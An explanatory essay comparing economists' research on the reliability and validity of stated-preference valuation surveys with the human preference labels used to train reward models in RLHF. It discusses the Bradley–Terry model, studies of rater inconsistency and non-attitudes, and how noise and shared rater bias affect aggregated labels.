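# What research on the validity of stated preferences teaches about human feedback data for AI training

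## How valuation surveys and pairwise feedback work

Stated preference methods use surveys to estimate the monetary value of things that aren't sold in markets, such as clean river water or a lower risk of illness. Researchers infer these preferences from what people say in a survey, not from what they do. Governments use such surveys in policy analysis, and litigants use them in claims for environmental damage.

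AI developers collect similar answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person reads two outputs of a language model and says which is better, and the developer trains the model to produce more of what people pick. In both fields, a statistical model turns many answers into scores or prices, and those numbers have important consequences. Economists have spent decades testing whether survey answers measure real preferences. How far their findings apply to feedback data depends partly on how similar the two procedures are.

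### Two kinds of valuation survey

A contingent valuation survey can estimate what cleaning up a polluted river is worth to nearby households. It describes the river as it is, the clean-up, the river afterwards, and how households would pay, such as through a one-time tax. Each respondent sees one randomly assigned price and votes for or against the clean-up at that price. In an invented example, 73% vote yes at $20, 50% at $60 and 27% at $100. Willingness to pay is the largest sum a person would give up to get something, and the median here is $60 because half the households would pay at least that much. *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (Johnston, Boyle and colleagues, 2016) reserves the term "contingent valuation" for surveys that value a change as an indivisible whole.

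A choice experiment takes the change apart. The respondent sees a card with two or more options that differ on several attributes, picks one, and often goes on to further cards with other combinations:

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe for swimming | yes | no |
| Fish species that return | 2 | 4 |
| Cost to your household | $60 | $50 |

The economist uses many such choices to estimate how much each attribute adds to a plan's appeal. Suppose that, in arbitrary units, safe swimming adds 1.5, each returning species adds 0.1 and each dollar of cost subtracts 0.02. Safe swimming is then worth 1.5/0.02 = $75 to a typical household, and each returning species is worth 0.1/0.02 = $5.

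Researchers can sometimes check a survey about a river against behaviour, such as the prices people pay for houses along the bank. Other goods allow no such check. People may be willing to pay to keep a remote coast clean though they will never go there, and only stated preference methods can measure these "non-use" values. Large sums came to depend on such measurements in 1989, when a US appeals court ruled that compensable damages include the value of a thing's mere existence and the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska. The federal government and the state commissioned contingent valuation studies of the harm to the public. After the parties settled, economists on Exxon's side published critiques arguing that the method could not reliably measure non-use values, and the federal agency in charge convened an expert panel, which reported in 1993. The dispute continued, and in 2012 Jerry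 Hausman, one of the critics, published an article on contingent valuation subtitled "From Dubious to Hopeless". Bishop and Boyle (2018), in *Reliability and Validity in Nonmarket Valuation*, call that a sweeping conclusion from limited and selective evidence. Researchers kept using stated preference methods despite the dispute, and by 2011 the literature held at least 7,500 such studies.

### From a preference label to a trained model

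Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that measures how well the learning system did. In a game, the score can serve as the reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that helps around the house, where nobody knows how to write a rule for computing the reward. The same is true of a chatbot that should be helpful and pleasant. But a person who can neither write the rule nor produce an ideal answer can often say which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds the reward from those judgments.

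Lambert, a researcher who has trained many such models, describes the standard method in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The developer first trains a language model on example conversations, so that it answers questions instead of just continuing text. Then the model writes two answers to each of a large set of prompts, and raters compare them. A rater is anyone who judges model outputs, whether a paid worker or a user, and the recorded result of one comparison is a preference label. Some rating interfaces offer a graded scale. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale with no tie option, while a common alternative has five points with a tie in the middle. Training usually discards the grades and uses only which answer the rater preferred.

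The labels train a reward model, typically a second copy of the language model with a small added layer that outputs a single score. Training adjusts it until the answers raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. In the last stage, the original model writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that established this method, the reward model stage used 33,000 prompts and the last stage 31,000. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the labelled pairs.

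Kaufmann and colleagues point out two practical advantages of splitting the work in two. Developers can examine the reward model by itself, and they can keep training the main model on outputs that no rater has seen. The second advantage is also a reason to worry about the labels. An economist can discount a survey estimate or throw it out, but a training algorithm pushes the model toward whatever raises the score, including any quirk that the reward model picked up from its raters. Lambert writes that when a run goes on too long, the score usually keeps climbing while the quality of the answers peaks and then falls.

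Human comparisons are no longer the only feedback used in training. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (November 2026) treats reinforcement learning on verifiable or rubric-graded rewards as a standard stage of training. A verifiable reward comes from a check that a computer can run, such as whether a program passes its tests. A rubric is a list of criteria that an AI judge can mark off. AI judges also stand in for human raters in plain comparisons, mostly because they cost less. In the September 2026 version of the book, Lambert estimates that one human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from a leading AI model costs under a cent.

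The work left to people is roughly whatever has no right answer: tone, style, and preferences that are hard to put into a rule. Lambert finds that cheaper substitutes have clearly not replaced human data altogether, and offers the rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but low in bias, while AI labels are low in noise but high in bias. Survey researchers would want evidence that human labels are low in bias.

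Human labels can also affect a model indirectly, through an AI judge trained on them. To train its model to be helpful, NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) has an AI judge compare every pair of answers that the model writes to a prompt. The judge assesses the strengths and weaknesses of both answers, then scores and ranks them. This method follows *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), whose developers trained their judge to match the rankings and scores in existing datasets. Those included NVIDIA's own HelpSteer3 preference data and votes from Arena, a public site where visitors compare anonymous models side by side. Faults in the human labels can therefore pass to the judge and then to the model. Comparisons are also used to test finished models. Lambert, in the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, reports that Arena reached annualized revenue of about $100 million in 2026, some eight months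 after it began selling such tests to companies.

### The formula the two fields share

Economists and AI developers turn choices into numbers with the same model. Give each option i a latent utility r_i, "latent" because nobody observes it. When someone compares two options, what counts is the utility plus a random error e_i, which stands for everything that varies between people and occasions, such as attention, mood, or a phrase that caught the eye. The person picks option 1 when

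r1 + e1 > r2 + e2.

To get a probability out of this one has to assume a shape for the errors. The usual choice is that they are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the chance that an error falls below t is exp(−exp(−t)). Hold e1 fixed at some value t. Option 1 then wins if e2 lies below t + r1 − r2, which happens with probability exp(−exp(−(t + r1 − r2))). Averaging over all the values that t can take gives

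P(1 over 2) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r1 − r2))).

Economists call this the logit model, and machine learning researchers call it the Bradley–Terry model, after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. In machine learning, r is the reward model's score. The Gumbel assumption is made for convenience, because normal errors give nearly the same curve but a messier formula. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 10 to both doesn't change the predicted choice probability.

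With the weights from the river survey, Plan A has a utility of 1.5 + 0.2 − 1.2 = 0.5 and Plan B has a utility of 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6. The difference is 1.1, so the probability of choosing Plan A is 1/(1 + exp(−1.1)), or about 0.75, and three in four respondents should pick it. Two chatbot answers with scores of 1.4 and 0.3 also differ by 1.1, so three in four raters should pick the first. Training works in the opposite direction, estimating the scores from the raters' choices. The loss for each label is −ln P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the rater's choice. In this example, the loss is 0.29 when the rater picks the higher-scoring answer and 1.39 when the rater picks the other. If 75 of 100 raters choose the first answer, the total loss is smallest when the scores differ by ln(75/25), or about 1.1.

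The trouble starts when the amount of error is unknown, as it always is. Multiply both errors by a factor s. A person now picks option 1 when r1 + s·e1 > r2 + s·e2, and dividing both sides by s does not change who wins, so

P(1 over 2) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r1 − r2)/s)).

If one group of raters sees a gap of 0.55 between two answers and has an s of 1, 63% pick the first answer. If a second group sees twice the gap, 1.1, but answers twice as erratically, with an s of 2, 63% still pick the first, because the formula divides the gap by s. When the second group sees twice the gap on every pair, the two groups' percentages always match, and no number of comparisons would be enough to distinguish them. A reward model trained on careless raters can therefore end up with exactly the same scores as one trained on careful raters who found the answers close.

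Valuation surveys can partly avoid this problem because price is one of the attributes. Halving every weight in the river example still gives swimming a value of 0.75/0.01 = $75, because the factor cancels. Preference labels contain no price, so a gap of 1.1 between two scores measures how often people would choose one answer over the other, not how much better they think it is.

The equivalence is exact only when noise scales all errors by the same factor. If 46% of the answers were instead coin flips and the rest followed the original scores, the pair would again split 63 to 37. But if a third answer scored another 1.1 below the second, 75% would prefer the first answer to the third under doubled noise, compared with 71% under coin flips. Telling the two kinds of noise apart from this difference takes several hundred labels on that one pair. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF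 May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a developer can defensibly train on. They object that the random utility model does not distinguish this person from someone with no opinion at all (which survey researchers call a non-attitude) or someone whose answers follow the order of presentation.

### Reliability and validity

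Reliability is how far a measurement gives the same result when repeated, and validity is how far it captures what it is meant to capture. Bishop and Boyle compare this to archery, where reliable arrows land close together, even if they are all in the outer ring, and valid arrows centre on the bull's eye, however widely they scatter. Statistically, reliability concerns variance and validity concerns bias. Both are matters of degree, and how much variance or bias is tolerable depends on the use. For example, if a survey is known to understate a project's benefit but its estimate still exceeds the cost, the estimate is good enough to show that the benefit exceeds the cost.

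The standard way to check reliability is to ask the same question again. Economists repeat a survey some months later, and AI developers show raters a pair they have already compared. If the repeat comes too soon, people may remember their earlier answers, and if it comes too late, their circumstances may have changed. One study found that Spaniards put a lower value on the effects of an oil spill in 2009 than in 2006, and attributed the drop to the recession in between.

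Survey retests often compare average values, which can hold steady while individuals change their answers. If each rater independently picks the first answer with probability 0.75 every time, the group will split about 75 to 25 on both occasions, yet about 37.5% of the raters will have changed their choice. An economist estimating a population average can tolerate these changes, but they are a problem for a developer who wants to fit a model to one user's taste.

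Validity is harder to assess. The true value, a person's willingness to pay, is the sum at which they would be exactly indifferent between paying for something and going without it, and nobody can observe indifference. Bishop and Boyle therefore rely on three kinds of indirect evidence from the wider social sciences.

Content validity is the extent to which the method and every step in carrying it out are suited to measuring the true value. Many surveys name a tax as the means of payment because a tax is a realistic way to fund a public project. But many people dislike taxes, and some will vote no to a tax when they would have paid the same sum in another form, which lowers the estimate. The wording of a feedback task can also weaken content validity. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that when raters are asked for the more "helpful" answer, one may look for information, another for emotional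 support and a third for something to act on. Each rater might give exactly the same answers a second time, so a retest would not reveal the problem.

To assess construct validity, researchers check whether a survey's results fit theory and common sense. In a contingent valuation survey, the share of yes votes should fall as the price rises, and Bishop and Boyle report that few if any studies fail this test. The test is weak, because a survey that doubled everyone's true value would also pass. Bishop and Boyle give more weight to comparisons between methods. In one analysis of studies that used both methods, contingent valuation estimates were on average 0.89 of the value inferred from behaviour, such as spending on travel to a site. Even close agreement is only suggestive, because both methods could err in the same direction.

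A developer can check preference labels by including pairs of answers where it is already known which one raters should prefer. Lambert describes a way to generate such pairs automatically, in which the prompt asks for an answer all in lowercase and only one of the two answers complies. If raters who were told to value following instructions do not favour that answer, something is wrong with the labels. This check tells the developer little about how raters judge tone or political balance, even when they choose the expected answer.

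Criterion validity compares the method with another that researchers already trust. In 1979 Richard Bishop, who co-wrote the framework, and Thomas Heberlein made this comparison using goose-hunting permits. They asked some hunters in a survey what they would sell a permit for, and made others real cash offers. Johnston and colleagues report that stated selling prices were about 60% higher than the real ones. The study also estimated what hunters would pay for a permit. The survey estimate agreed with one derived from travel costs, but both were below the cash price at which hunters were willing to sell. This second gap is harder to interpret, because a person may honestly demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it.

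The equivalent check for feedback is easiest to run on code. Raters compare two programs, the developer runs both against a set of tests the raters have not seen, and the share of labels that favour the working program measures how well the labels track correctness. But a developer who has such tests can train on them directly and hardly needs the labels. Bishop and Boyle make the same point about surveys, arguing that if the trusted method were cheap and widely usable, nobody would use the doubtful one. Strong criterion evidence is therefore scarcest for non-use values and for judgments of tone, where surveys or raters are the only way to measure them. Applying a good result from goose permits to a remote coast, or from code to tone, assumes that people answer both kinds of question in the same way.

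## The view that many feedback labels do not record preferences

A rater who compares two answers has to click something, and the dataset records the click as a preference even if the rater had none. The label looks the same either way. Starting from this problem, Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers need to find out whether labels contain preferences at all before combining them, but have put very little effort into this and a great deal into methods of combining.

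### Validity before aggregation

The standard method assumes that each rater has a preference between the answers, that the task captures it, and that combining many raters' labels recovers a common signal. Researchers in "pluralistic alignment", who want AI to serve people with conflicting values, already dispute the third assumption because majority votes erase minority preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues dispute the first two, so their criticism also applies to pluralistic methods. For example, personalizing a model to a rater's taste is pointless if the rater has no stable taste on the matter.

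More labels may not help, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 people compare two answers. Forty have a real preference and split evenly. The other 60 have none but must choose, and 40 of them pick the longer answer because it looks more thorough. The longer answer wins 60 to 40, and the reward model learns to score it higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.4. With a million such raters, the percentage split and the learned gap would be the same.

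The paper accepts that people probably do have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Its argument concerns judgments of harm, political neutrality, emotional support or controversial advice. The conference listing has a milder title, *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, and raises only the possibility that current practice treats noise as signal.

Ghafouri and colleagues sort answers into four types:

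| Type | Diagnostic sign | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no preference and answers because the task demands it | Repeated answers disagree widely on content that gives no reason for a preference | Exclude the label or reduce its weight |
| Constructed preference: the rater forms a judgment on the spot from whatever stands out | Answers change with the wording when the meaning stays the same | Improve the question and interpret answers with caution |
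| Measurement artifact: the rater misread the material or misunderstood the task | Scores make no sense, such as a high score for a reply that only repeats the prompt | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | Answers hold over time and across wordings, fit the person's related views and predict behaviour | Train on it, with pluralistic methods where people disagree |

The categories are not sharply separated. The paper concedes that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce identical answers, so it uses the content of the question to decide between them.

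### The survey research behind the four types

The idea of a non-attitude goes back to a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse. Researchers had asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many people changed sides between interviews on whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Answers four years apart agreed about as much as answers two years apart, but they would have agreed less if opinions had been drifting slowly. Converse concluded that a minority held a fixed opinion and the rest were in effect answering at random. Ghafouri and colleagues, following the survey researcher Jon Krosnick, explain that people without an opinion answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague questions can make people with steady views look just as unstable.

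Constructed preference, which Paul Slovic described in 1995, is a less drastic idea. People care about various things but have no ready ranking that covers every question, so they form one when asked. The result depends on the question, and some people reverse a choice when "90% survival" is reworded as "10% mortality". A constructed answer still carries information about what matters to the person, but a developer who rewords the question may get a different answer.

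Daniel Kahneman, Ilana Ritov and David Schkade made a related argument about valuation surveys in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (1999). They argued that people who state what they would pay to protect seabirds are mostly reporting, in dollars, how strongly they feel about seabirds. The feeling may be sincere and stable, but it isn't a price. It is a response to a typical image, such as one oil-covered bird, and depends little on how many birds the money would save.

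Attitude expression is not one of the four types in the table, and consistency checks would miss it, because a person with a strong feeling can give the same answer every time. It might appear in ratings of harmfulness. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to score 150 prompts from 0 to 100 for the harm that would follow if an AI gave a helpful and accurate answer. One prompt that divided them asked which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. To estimate the consequences, a rater has to think about who asks such questions and what the answer adds to what those people could easily find. A rater who is expressing an attitude instead gives a higher score because self-harm is horrible.

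Prompts about crime, self-harm or harm to children got higher scores than prompts about psychological or social harm. Raters could have judged the physical dangers to be worse, or they could have reacted more strongly to those topics. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need pairs of prompts on the same topic with different consequences, such as one question that any encyclopedia answers and one whose answer is hard to find. A rater expressing an attitude toward the topic would score both about the same.

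Helpfulness ratings are open to the same doubt. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) found that refusals scored about 9 points lower than other replies on a 100-point scale, after controlling for length and formatting. This could mean that refusals don't help people, or that people resent being refused.

### Identical replies with different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues tested their view on two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PRISM, 1,396 people held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. In the first turn, up to four models reply, the participant scores each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the highest-scoring model continues the conversation. In each later turn, the participant sees two replies from that model. The software records the slider position as a number from 1 to 100, which the participant doesn't see.

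The paper found 683 pairs in which one person had scored nearly the same material twice. The scores differed by 15 points or more in 136 of them (20%). Keeping only pairs with the same prompt, reply and model left 44 cases, with an average difference of 35 points. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. The paper classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

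These 44 cases cannot show how common the problem is, because they were selected for having a large difference. The 20% is also not a rate for identical replies, because the two replies differed in 71 of the 136 pairs. Kirk and colleagues had already looked at all the cases in which a participant's opening prompt drew identical replies, usually from two versions of one model. By coincidence, there were also 44 of these. Their median difference was 1 point, the mean was 5.8, and three quarters of the differences were 6.25 or less.

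It is also doubtful that the repeats in Ghafouri and colleagues' 44 cases happened on different occasions, as the paper assumes. After the first turn, one model replies twice on the same screen, and sometimes the two replies are identical. Some of the printed examples almost certainly arose this way. In one, the user says thank you and the model refers back to its tips on investing. This could be a repeat from another day only if the same person had the same conversation twice. Ratings made seconds apart don't measure stability over time, and the paper's own guidelines call for at least 20 other items between a rating and its repeat.

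Four of the nine PRISM examples in the paper include a score of exactly 50. If the slider starts in the middle, a participant could produce this pattern by moving the slider for one of two identical texts and ignoring the other, which would be reasonable. The dataset would still record one copy as better than the other. This supports the paper's main point that a label can exist without a preference, even if it doesn't show a person's opinions changing.

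All 18 cases of greetings, thanks and similar exchanges were classified as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 cases involving opinions, values or creative tasks were. The paper presents this as evidence that its categories are meaningful. But the coders asked of each case whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about such content, so the coding method largely produced the pattern. Converse found non-attitudes on political questions, where one would expect people to have opinions, whereas under this coding an erratic answer about politics usually counts as a constructed preference. Only 4 of the 44 cases involved contested values. The paper's evidence for non-attitudes in PRISM therefore comes from small talk and factual questions, not from the judgments that most worry the researchers.

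The paper also reports that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 20%. An appendix that uses the same similarity threshold reports 43,933 pairs rather than 683, with 55% of them inconsistent. Kirk and colleagues count 42,306 pairs of competing replies to the same opening prompt. Because the two totals are so close, the larger pool probably consists mostly of different models' replies to the same prompt, and a rater who scores those replies differently is doing the task correctly.

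### Harm ratings and the wording of a request

PluriHarms provides better evidence, because its raters scored all 150 prompts in random order. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts. They judged three pairs equivalent in meaning, and in each of the other four they judged one prompt more harmful. Across the seven prompt pairs, 240 of 673 pairs of scores differed by 15 points or more, which the paper reports as an inconsistency rate of 36%. But this count includes the four prompt pairs whose scores should differ. In the paper's later classification, 106 of the 240 come from raters who correctly gave the more harmful prompt the higher score.

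The figure is cleaner for the three equivalent pairs of prompts, where 47 of 281 pairs of scores (16.7%) differed by more than 30 points. The rate was 5% for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, 22% for two questions about finding security flaws in an app, and 24% for two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One rater gave one of the reactor requests a score of 100 and the other a score of 0.

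The average scores for the two app questions were almost equal, at 48 and 49, so the individual differences cancelled out. For the reactor prompts the averages were 80 and 65, and adding raters would not close that gap. The gap may partly reflect a difference in meaning, since one prompt mentions ignoring alarms while the other refers to maximizing power output, which sounds more like something an operator might want. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, so it can't show how often a rater's score would have moved 30 points on identical wording. The 16.7% therefore includes both sensitivity to wording and ordinary inconsistency, but either would be a serious problem for a developer who treats each score as a fixed opinion.

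### Consistent raters and harsh raters

The paper's most important claim for safety is that inconsistent raters are also more lenient. To measure consistency, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm. For each rater and each theme with at least five prompts, they calculated

ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected for the same number of that rater's scores drawn at random.

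A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within the theme as in general, which the paper treats as a sign of weak or absent preferences. Raters with ratios below the median gave scores 13 points higher on average. Across raters, the correlation between the ratio and the average harm score was −0.65.

The ratio is based on a rater's scores for different prompts within a theme, so it is not a repeat test. PluriHarms deliberately includes prompts ranging from benign to harmful, so a rater who distinguishes mild prompts from severe ones will give varied scores within a theme. In the paper's statistical model of the ratio, about half of the variation that the predictors did not explain was between themes, and only about a ninth was between raters. The ratio may depend more on how mixed the prompts in a theme are than on who rates them.

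Harsh raters could also look consistent because they run out of scale. A rater who puts everything near 100 would easily pass a test that allows a 15-point difference. The ratio partly corrects for this, because such a rater's scores hardly vary in any theme, so both variances shrink together. But it doesn't correct for a rater whose scores bunch at the top only on dangerous prompts. Take two imaginary raters who would repeat each of their scores exactly:

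| | Five dangerous prompts in one theme | Five everyday prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 |
| Harsh rater | 90, 95, 100, 100, 100 | 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 |

On the dangerous theme, the lenient rater's ratio is 250/1,139, or 0.22, and the harsh rater's is 20/2,139, or 0.01. The harsh rater therefore looks far more consistent, although both are perfectly stable. This effect could explain some of the −0.65 correlation. Recalculating the correlation without the themes that average near either end of the scale would show how much.

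The study then simulated small panels by drawing five raters at a time and labeling a prompt harmful if most of them had scored it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels from the more consistent half reversed the label on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. According to the abstract, filtering out inconsistent raters flips 18.6% of majority labels, but 17 of 150 prompts is 11.3%. The published figure probably combines both filters, since 17 and 11 add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%, but a developer would use only one of them. Even panels drawn from a random half of the raters would reverse some labels where opinion is nearly even. The study leaves open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

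### From scores to choices

All of this evidence concerns scores, but reward models usually learn from choices. If a rater gives two answers 80 and 70 on Monday, then 50 and 40 in a stricter mood on Tuesday, both scores fall by 30 points but the preference label stays the same. Unstable scores can therefore exaggerate the instability of labels. Small changes in scores can also understate it, because a shift of a few points can reverse the choice between two nearly equal answers. Studies that repeat the comparison itself are better evidence of how stable labels are. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete outputs is sometimes a more direct task than the survey questions behind their argument.

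A wide gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers doesn't show that the labels record preferences either. In PRISM, chosen replies average 81.7 and the rest 54.1, according to *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026). But PRISM defines the chosen reply as the one with the highest score, so there would be a gap even if people moved the sliders at random. Two random scores with the same spread as PRISM's (a standard deviation of 29 points) would differ by about 33 points on average. The observed gap of 28 points therefore cannot rule out random answers, though it does not show that participants gave them.

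### Inattention and cost

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that carelessness alone does not explain the inconsistencies, because they vary with wording and content and persist among people who pass attention checks and answer consistently on unambiguous items. They also found no separate cluster of bad raters to remove, and demographic and psychological traits did little to predict who would be inconsistent.

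This makes it unlikely that a few careless people explain everything, but fatigue remains possible. The median PluriHarms session lasted 65 minutes and covered 60 questionnaire items as well as the 150 prompts. A rater could pass the two catch questions in the questionnaire and then tire during the ratings that followed. Inattention would also affect some prompts more than others, since even a distracted person can see that a question about an executive's degree is harmless. A developer needs to know the cause because shorter sessions help tired raters but not people who have no opinion.

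The authors respond to concerns about cost by saying that a developer can learn a good deal from repeating only 5–8% of items. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15–20 repeats per rater, which would be enough to identify someone who answers at random but not to measure small differences in consistency among the other raters. With 20 repeated comparisons, a rater whose true rate of self-agreement is 75% could easily give the same answer on anywhere from 55% to 95% of them.

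### Letting raters decline to choose

If some raters have no preference, the obvious remedy is to let them say so. In the example with 100 people, the sixty without a view would opt out, the other forty would split evenly, and the reward model would not learn to favour length. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend offering an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option, not penalising raters who use it, and recording which items they use it for.

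People do use such options when they have them. Visitors to Arena can declare a tie or say that both answers are bad. Kirk and colleagues found that these made up 31% of votes in the Arena data they compared with PRISM. In PRISM, 20% of comparisons between opening replies counted as ties under a five-point threshold for the difference in scores. Kirk and colleagues recommend a threshold between 5 and 10 points.

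A rater who calls two answers equally good is making a judgment, which means that the two scores should be close, but a rater who cannot judge leaves missing data. Suppose 30 people choose answer A, 10 choose B and 60 press a button marked "no preference". If the developer drops the 60, A wins 75% of the remaining labels and the gap in scores is 1.1. If the developer counts each of them as half a win for both answers, A wins 60% and the gap is 0.4. Counting half wins is right if the 60 found the answers equally good, and dropping them is more defensible if they couldn't judge. With a single button for both responses, the developer can't tell which treatment to use.

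There is good survey evidence that forcing an answer creates false opinions. In one experiment, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist. About a third gave an opinion, and far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had one.

The evidence against offering a "no opinion" option is that it also attracts people who could have answered. In 2002 Krosnick and colleagues reported nine experiments in which only some respondents were offered the option. It appealed most to people with less education and those who put in little effort, and respondents chose it more often late in the questionnaire. If the option had mainly been removing non-attitudes, leaving it out should have made answers less consistent over time, but it did not.

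In 1993 an expert panel recommended that valuation surveys include a "would not vote" option. Richard Carson and colleagues then tested the option in a survey on preventing another oil spill like that of the Exxon Valdez. When they counted the people who chose it as votes against the programme, the results matched those of the ordinary yes-or-no version. This solution does not carry over to preference labels, because neither of two chatbot answers keeps things as they are, the way a vote against a programme does. A developer therefore has no natural way to count people who decline to choose.

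Paid raters also have an incentive to decline, because declining is quicker than reading two long answers. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) discards low-confidence answers on the grounds that, on online platforms, they often come from people who are disengaged or rushing rather than truly uncertain. The same people might use a "cannot judge" button the most. A developer can test this by giving the button to a random half of the raters and repeating some comparisons in both halves. If the button removes non-attitudes, the remaining labels should match their repeats more often than labels from raters who had to choose. If there are fewer labels but they match no more often, the button is discarding real judgments.

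## The view that averaging and noise models are enough

A developer can accept that raters contradict themselves and still train on their labels. On this view, each label is a noisy measurement, and the average of many labels is what matters. A statistical model can estimate and correct for differences in how careful raters are and how hard pairs are to compare. Ghafouri and colleagues think the strongest defence of standard practice is that, although current noise models may be imperfect, the field already has the tools to improve them.

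### Why independent errors cancel

Inconsistent raters can produce accurate data when their labels are combined. Suppose one of two answers is better, and each label independently picks it with probability 0.8. A rater who judges the pair twice makes the same choice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so almost a third of repeats contradict the first choice. But the majority of five raters picks the better answer 94% of the time. This is the sum of the chances that three, four or all five pick it (0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328).

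Most preference datasets don't have five labels per pair, but averaging can work without them. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows this with a proof in which each pair of m answers is compared once. Each answer's win rate is then an average over m − 1 separate labels, so random errors largely cancel as m grows. A reward model pools labels in a similar way when it fits one scoring function to many different pairs.

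Random errors also don't change which answer is preferred overall, as long as fewer than half the labels are reversed. If 75% of raters prefer answer A and a random 20% of labels are reversed, A's share falls to 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 65%. The learned gap in scores shrinks from 1.1 to 0.6, but A still scores higher. If the error rate is the same for every pair, the scores move closer together but keep their order.

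Economists defend valuation surveys on the same grounds. Their model includes an error term, so a household that would pay about $60 for a clean river may vote yes at that price one day and no the next without contradicting the model. With 1,000 respondents at that price, the estimated share of yes votes will usually be within about 3 percentage points of the true share. Economists can also fit mixed logit models, which let the weights on swimming, fish and cost differ between respondents.

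Simulations support the argument for reward models. Aouad and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller ones on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. In one version they drew each label at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which reversed 33.6% of labels. The best true reward the smaller models could achieve still rose with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, much as it had without noise. The fit was slightly looser, and they suspect the trend takes more data to become clear when labels are noisy. But adding data helps slowly, because going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

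This kind of noise is also mild. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, 48% of labels are wrong when the true gap is 0.1, but only 5% when it is 3, so most errors occur where the choice hardly matters. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a harsher test, in which random labels replaced real ones regardless of the gap. A reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test set, fell from 84% to 76% when half the labels were random, and to 53%, close to chance, when all of them were.

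Unbiased noise still has a cost. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, studied regret, the true reward lost by choosing whatever the learned model scores highest. They proved that

regret ≤ c × (squared error of the learned scores)^(1/(3 − 2α)),

where c is a constant and α runs from 0, with no assumption about how clear preferences are, towards 1, where raters clearly favour the best answer to nearly every prompt. Cutting the squared error by a factor of 1,000 lowers this limit only tenfold at α = 0, but almost a thousandfold as α approaches 1. In simulations, regret rose as the researchers made more of the comparisons near coin flips. Their guarantee that more data reduces the error assumes that the formula linking scores to choices is correct.

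### When raters share an error

Now suppose that on some pairs the worse answer has a feature that attracts most raters, such as a confident tone, and the chance of picking the better answer falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The raters still answer independently of each other, but their errors now lean the same way:

| | Ordinary pairs | Pairs with a shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| One rater is right | 80% | 40% |
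| A rater repeats the same answer | 68% | 52% |
| A majority of 5 is right | 94% | 32% |
| A majority of 25 is right | over 99.9% | 15% |
| A majority of 101 is right | over 99.9% | 2% |

Adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong on the biased pairs, but overall accuracy can still rise. If one pair in five is biased, overall accuracy rises from 72% with one rater to 82% with five, so a developer who looks only at the total would conclude that more raters help.

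The calculation assumes that one answer is better, that raters can't declare a tie, that every rater has the same chance of being right on a given kind of pair, and that raters don't remember their first answer when they repeat a comparison. If raters differ in skill, the percentages change, but a large panel still picks the worse answer whenever its average chance of being right is below one half.

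Repeating comparisons would not reliably expose the bias. At 52% self-agreement, the biased pairs look like pure noise, and the usual response to noise is to add raters. A stronger bias would be even harder to notice. A rater who is right 20% of the time agrees with themselves 0.2² + 0.8² = 68% of the time, as often as a rater who is right 80% of the time. Two raters with the same accuracy, whether 20% or 80%, also agree with each other 68% of the time, so agreement between raters would not reliably expose the bias either.

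Surveys have the same problem, since a larger sample does nothing to offset respondents' dislike of taxes.

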